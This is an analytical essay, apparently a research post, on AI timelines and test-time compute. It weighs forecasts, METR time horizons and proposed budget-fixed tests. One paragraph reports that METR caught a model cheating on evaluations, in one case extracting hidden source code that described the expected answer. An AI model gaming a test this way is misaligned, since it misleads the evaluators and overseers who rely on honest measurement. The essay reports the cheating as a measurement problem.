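Ord and Tillman's conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Ord mostly considers when people will be able to afford to use an ability widely, while Tillman considers when it will first appear. OpenAI's 130-billion-token attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem fits both accounts. They disagree about where longer runs stop helping. Ord wrote in 2025 that gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. Tillman thinks that, where models can extrapolate, the limit might be anywhere from a thousand to a million times the compute usually used per task in training, or there may be no limit.

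### If search matters mainly through training

Ord describes how search could shorten timelines through expert iteration applied to general reasoning. If each new model learns to give the improved answers without the extra test-time compute, the amount used per answer need not rise, and his main argument for slower progress would no longer apply.

How quickly this works depends on how long each round takes and how much of the gain the new model keeps. Ord estimates that AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 rounds in 40 days, or one every 50 minutes. A round with a large language model would take far longer. Suppose it takes three months and the new model keeps half of the gain from a tenfold increase in test-time compute. Four rounds a year would then be equivalent to two tenfold increases, without using more compute per answer. If the model keeps only a tenth of the gain and each round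 takes a year, the same two increases would take 20 years.

Ord doubts that developers can make the process work for language models. It might level off quickly, require a larger model each round, or work only in mathematics and programming. When he wrote in October 2025, no laboratory was known to have used it successfully in this form.

In a milder version, developers use search to write better training text for the next base model. Ord thinks this would revive the ordinary scaling of training rather than cause an explosion. In either version, much of the progress could happen inside a company before the public sees it, so trends in released models are a poor warning.

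### If language models are the wrong approach

LeCun holds that language models will not lead to human-level AI, with or without search. If he is right, a model's time horizon has little to do with the arrival of human-level AI, which needs a world model that cannot be learned from text. Time horizons on programming tasks could keep doubling for years without any system becoming general in the broad sense.

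LeCun's view does not by itself imply a long wait, and he has spoken of human-level AI arriving within several years by means other than language models. Search could indirectly shorten the wait if it makes language-model agents good enough at AI research to discover the approach he thinks is missing, even if language models never reach human level themselves. A forecaster who agrees with LeCun about architecture would still need to estimate how much of AI research such agents can do.

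### How current forecasts treat test-time compute

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes the most detailed forecasts. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The authors' median dates were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

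Their model uses effective compute, and they estimate how much of it an Automated Coder needs from METR's time horizons, from revenue, and from how much AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the last method, AI makes programmers u times as fast, and u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2 at the time, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that u would be 20 for an Automated Coder. For u − 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

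Test-time compute affects such a calculation through the data. Programmers get their speed-up from agents that may use millions of tokens on a task, and extending the trend assumes that whatever caused it will continue. If companies had been raising their token budgets quickly, a forecaster would need to ask how long they could keep doing so. The August model did assume that better software helps only after a company has trained a model with it, a restriction that matters for search and makes a very sudden takeoff less likely.

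Three months later, the same group moved its dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

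The biggest reason for the change was a METR report from 5 November 2026, which four researchers wrote after 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

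Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecaster's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Their new estimates for when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive ranged from February 2027, based only on the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure, to mid-2028, extrapolated from employees' own reports of how much AI helped them.

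There are reasons to be cautious about these dates. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". Infobae notes that METR itself warned that tasks with easily checked answers may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

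Surveys of forecasters give much later dates for some milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May 2026 and reported the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can predict when a system will meet a list of criteria. The criteria for "weakly general" AI are tests such as passing for human in a conversation and playing an old video game. The criteria for the "first general AI system" also include assembling a model car, which depends on robotics.

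| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Company prefers AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
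| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The last two are medians that assume such AI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that was 80%. The Metaculus and panel figures all predate METR's report. Forecasters in both groups gave a date and decided for themselves how much to allow for test-time compute, so a median of 2050 could include many different beliefs about search. The AI Futures Project's forecast differs from the panel's partly because they use different milestones. A company could automate its own research long before AI outperformed strong professionals in law, teaching and every other desk job, especially if search works best where answers are easy to check.

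### What the speed-up since 2024 shows

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, was 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score has therefore risen faster in the period of reasoning models, but the rate has not increased further.

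Tillman connects the faster growth to test-time scaling. The timing fits roughly, although o1-preview came out five months after the break that Epoch AI found. Trend breaks are hard to date exactly, so this gap does not refute the connection, but it leaves open other causes, such as better training data or improvements in models that did not reason at length.

METR's doubling times have also shortened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The AI Futures Project then used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in its April forecast, and its *Q1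 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

These doubling times differ partly because they cover different periods and sets of tasks. By May 2026 METR also considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because too few tasks were that long. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the AI systems were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

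AI systems may be improving more slowly at ordinary work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. He found that the length of task its AI systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to grade them. Four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks that employees give to AI can change as they learn what it can do. But if he is right, forecasters who extend METR's trend to real research will predict automation too early.

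We can't tell from Epoch AI's index or METR's trend how much of the speed-up came from search. Reasoning models write far more tokens, but they also arrived with more reinforcement learning, new training data and better software around them, and benchmark scores combine all of these effects. Setting the same token limit for every model doesn't separate them. In METR's first study, most models stopped improving well below their limits, so a newer model could use several times as many tokens as an older one under the same limit and simply appear to be a better model.

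The METR report on Anthropic has a similar gap. Even with faster growth in training compute ruled out, larger test-time budgets could explain part of the acceleration, both in the tests and in the AI-assisted research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the data from public models alone could still reflect steady progress with a single jump when Claude Mythos was released. The acceleration becomes clear only with Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders cannot run at a fixed budget.

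## Forecasts that would test the views

A forecast can test the views on search only if those views imply different results. The forecaster must also fix the budget in advance, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a better result came from a better model or from more spending.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates from internal figures that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Spending also rose, and in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. The success rates may have risen because the agents improved or because researchers let them run for longer, and most likely for both reasons.

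The scoring rules also need to be set in advance. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs with cheating, so two forecasters with different predictions could both claim to have been right.

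### Why a record score settles little

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3, and its successor, Opus 5, scored 30.2%. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize attributes the jump to better logical reasoning, which lets the model explore and plan more independently. Optimists and sceptics about search would both have expected some model to break the record. Optimists can count the result as a success for search, while sceptics can reply that Opus 5 is a better-trained model and that the games have fixed rules.

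A more useful experiment would give Opus 4.8 a hundred times its original budget. If it still scored about 2%, the improvement must have come from training. If it reached 20%, search could replace much of that training. The software around the model would have to stay the same, since Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* and others point out how much GPT-6 Astra's score on the same games depends on that software.

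METR notes that a single score, measured at any reasonable budget, describes a model well if performance stops rising at a modest cost. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, the score partly reflects the size of the budget.

### Eight measurements

In the table, optimists expect larger search budgets to keep improving results, including on work that is hard to check. Sceptics expect the gains to level off, to be limited to checkable tasks, or to cost more than hiring people to do the same work. Results between the two predictions would not strongly favour either side.

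| Measurement | Latest value | Optimists expect | Sceptics expect | Source and date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of METR's 50% time horizon | 3.6 months | 4 months or less | 7 months or more | METR, December 2027 | Slowdown published, numbers proposed |
| Benchmarks on which newer models' scores climb faster with extra tokens, once they start to climb | 5 of 6 (all but HealthBench) | 5 or 6 | 3 or fewer | AISI, December 2027 | Directions published, numbers proposed |
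| Gain from 50 million to 500 million tokens on cybersecurity tasks | No result; ten of ten models still improving at 50 million | 10 points or more | Under 3 points | AISI, June 2027 | Proposed |
| Gain per tenfold increase in tokens on HealthBench, without feedback | 0.04 points | 2 points or more | Under 0.5 points | AISI, December 2027 | Proposed |
| Cost of one success on a task that takes a person 40 hours | No result; a person costs $4,800 | Under $500 | Over $4,800 | METR, December 2027 | Proposed |
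| Expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun | $3,300 | Over $30,000 | Under $10,000 | METR, June 2027 | Proposed |
| Extra Erdős problems solved with $3,000 each instead of $300 | No result; 2 of 68 solved at $300 | 5 or more | 0 or 1 | Epoch AI, June 2027 | Proposed |
| ARC-AGI-3 score with reasoning switched off, Standard harness | 35.2% | 60% or more | Under 45% | ARC Prize, December 2027 | Proposed |

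Nobody has published a forecast with the numbers marked "proposed". The organisations in the table have the tasks but have not promised to run these tests. The June dates are for measurements that could be made with existing models.

The second row tests whether search's lead keeps growing, as Tillman expects, or stops growing, as Villalobos and Atkinson would predict. Old and new models must be tested over the same range of budgets.

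For the cybersecurity tasks, it would be better to forecast the gain in score across a full tenfold increase in budget than the budget at which scores level off, because a gain over that range is harder to produce by luck. Under the usual definition, from McFadyen and colleagues, a curve has levelled off if the last doubling of the budget adds points at a rate below one per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points for the doubling. Their main cybersecurity benchmark has 71 tasks with five runs each, so 0.3 points is roughly one extra success in 355 runs. On FrontierMath, with only 12 problems, a single extra success puts a model well above the threshold. The tasks must also be hard enough that the model starts well below 100%, because a curve that flattens at a perfect score is not evidence against search.

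The HealthBench figure comes from a gain of 0.11 points between 16,000 and 10 million tokens, and it counts the best answer in each run. A fair test would count only the system's final submission. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a language model choosing among the submissions could recover much of the lost score on some benchmarks. The test should allow this, as long as the choosing model's tokens come out of the same budget. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on another suitable task, a set of conceptual arguments that already have ratings. The tester can use the ratings to score the model's answers, but the model has nothing to check them against.

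The expenditure horizon is easy to inflate by accident. METR wants a problem that the agent has not trained on and whose later solutions it does not know. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose whether they train on NanoGPT, and METR found contaminated training data when it started agents from an older record. The thresholds are also meaningful only if the human cost stays at $2,500 per 1% improvement. At that price, a $30,000 horizon requires the agent to make training about 12% faster, whereas Opus 4.8 made it 1.5% faster.

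The Erdős test should use the same model at both budgets and include only the 51 problems for which Epoch AI lists no solution. At $3,000 per problem, the larger run would cost at most $153,000.

The last row tests whether developers can train a model to do without search what its predecessor needed search to do. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort, so a successor that scored 60% with reasoning off would nearly match it. Even then, the successor could still explore by trying moves in the game and keeping notes on what happened.

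### Published questions that come close

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel to forecast METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, but the question doesn't fix a token budget. In its original study, METR gave models enough tokens for their success rates to level off, so the exact limit hardly mattered. If newer models keep improving with more tokens, the horizon will depend on where METR sets the limit, and the panel is partly forecasting how much METR will spend. Without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeed so often on AISI's cybersecurity tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

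*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, bears more directly on the dispute. It calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. This reasoning is close to Ord's argument. The forecast doesn't fix the budget either, so continued fast growth would be only weak evidence against the sceptics if companies were also paying for much longer runs.

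GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, publishes cost alongside performance. It covers 11 fields, from chip design to law, and gives each task a limit of eight hours. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, the results in November 2026 were:

| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
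| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 | $428 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | $149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | $562 |

The last column leaves out the cost of recognising a success. Every model scored zero in law. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. It plans to update the results every three to six months. Someone would have to add what a professional charges for the same tasks before GDPx could test the fourth premise. SemiAnalysis would have to run each model at several budgets to test whether search helps.

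### One update, worked through

Suppose someone starts at even odds between the optimists and the sceptics, and METR then publishes a new expenditure horizon. The forecaster has to decide beforehand how likely each result would be if either side were right. With invented probabilities:

| Horizon | If optimists are right | If sceptics are right | New odds | New chance that optimists are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
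| Over $30,000 | 45% | 10% | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| $10,000 to $30,000 | 35% | 25% | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| Under $10,000 | 20% | 65% | 0.31 to 1 | 24% |

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. For a horizon over $30,000, that is 1 × 45/10, or 4.5 to 1.

A new record on a popular benchmark would barely change this forecaster's view. If optimists had given the record a 95% chance and sceptics 90%, seeing it would raise the forecaster's probability that the optimists are right from 50% to about 51%.

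The answer depends a good deal on the middle columns. If sceptics think a horizon over $30,000 has a 25% chance, perhaps because a much better model could reach it without unusually long runs, the same result raises the forecaster's probability only to 64%. An exceptional new model might also do well on NanoGPT and the Erdős problems for the same reason, so multiplying by 4.5 twice would count some of the evidence twice. The calculation leaves out the possibility that both sides are wrong, for instance because search works well in some fields that are hard to check and badly in others.

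### How earlier predictions turned out

In his first essay, in 2024, McLaughlin asked whether search would let people start automating AI research immediately. It did not. Progress was fast, but it took several further generations of training. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed just under half of two-to-four-hour research tasks, and OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, written after OpenAI announced o3, more modestly called it likely that spending more compute at run-time "reliably improves model performance", citing results such as 25% on FrontierMath. This claim has held up well in mathematics and cybersecurity but failed on medical conversations, where AISI's longer runs barely improved performance.

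In his second essay, in November 2024, McLaughlin predicted that reasoning models would not improve at work that is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR's latest tests found models still behind people at such work. This fits his prediction but doesn't confirm it, because models could have improved a lot since 2024 and still be worse than people. OpenAI's figures don't neatly match his distinction between work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check. Its agents succeeded in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code for serving models, although code is usually among the easier things to check.

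Sceptics of the *AI 2027* scenario were right about 2025 but did worse the following year. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted that GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes. A reader replied that the scenario had this horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year, and called the result strong evidence against its model of accelerating growth. Another noted that the best score on a software benchmark was 75%, while the scenario required 85% by the end of the month. Progress in 2025 did fall behind the scenario, even by the *AI 2027* team's own later estimate.

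By November 2026, however, thezvi put the speed-up of AI research several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, and METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI Futures Project calculated a factor of 1.7 from METR's study of Anthropic. That figure deserves some caution because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

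The forecast that time horizons would return to slower growth by the end of 2027 has not come true so far. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length still doubles every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, the same pace as at the start of 2026, though METR has since changed its tasks, so the two growth rates are not strictly comparable.

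Ord's prediction of slower progress from 2027 is also undecided. He seems to have been right that people would spend much more on running models. At October's rate, the median OpenAI researcher would use about $600,000 worth of agent work in 250 working days, and the top tenth of users would each use at least $5.75 million. These figures are based on list prices, which are probably well above OpenAI's computing costs, and they don't show whether agents have become more expensive relative to the work they complete.

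### Publishing performance against budget

Better tests would be easier to run if developers published more than one score per model. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (mid-2026), Noam Brown argued that single-number benchmarks hide trends in both capability and safety, and proposed that evaluators publish curves of performance against compute. He also wants companies to revise their preparedness frameworks, the rules that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, to account for the large compute budgets that people will realistically use.

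McFadyen and colleagues make much the same recommendation and add that evaluators should state how many answers a model may submit and what feedback it receives. With such curves, anyone could work out most of the first four rows in the table above. They could compare a new model with an old one at the same budget, or see how much the old model would have gained from a larger budget.

The most important part of the curve is the hardest to measure because it requires long runs. In McFadyen and colleagues' list of models, Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by three months, as GPT-5.4 did GPT-5.2. A three-month run started when a model was released would therefore finish at about the time its successor came out. Testers have even less time before a release. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days, and one of METR's $10,000 NanoGPT runs takes five days.

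The full evaluation by Jorgensen and colleagues takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or almost 27 billion in all. Shorter runs can replace some of this, and 20 of them were enough to tell model generations apart. But short runs are a poor guide to which new tasks a model will solve, and those tasks matter for a forecast about longer runs. The start of a long run may not be representative either. METR points out that a person who expects to work for a week approaches a problem differently from one who has a day, and agents that know their budget may too.

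OpenAI ran 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, fitting about 100 years of combined running time into 88 hours. Such a run measures how well agents divide work, but a model could be good at this and still lose track of a single argument after a week.

Testers can also keep running a model after its developer has replaced it. The results would come too late to inform the decision to release the model, but could still show whether its performance keeps rising with a larger budget. Someone who started long runs with Astra in December 2026 could have results for the cybersecurity and Erdős rows by June 2027, even if OpenAI has a newer model by then.
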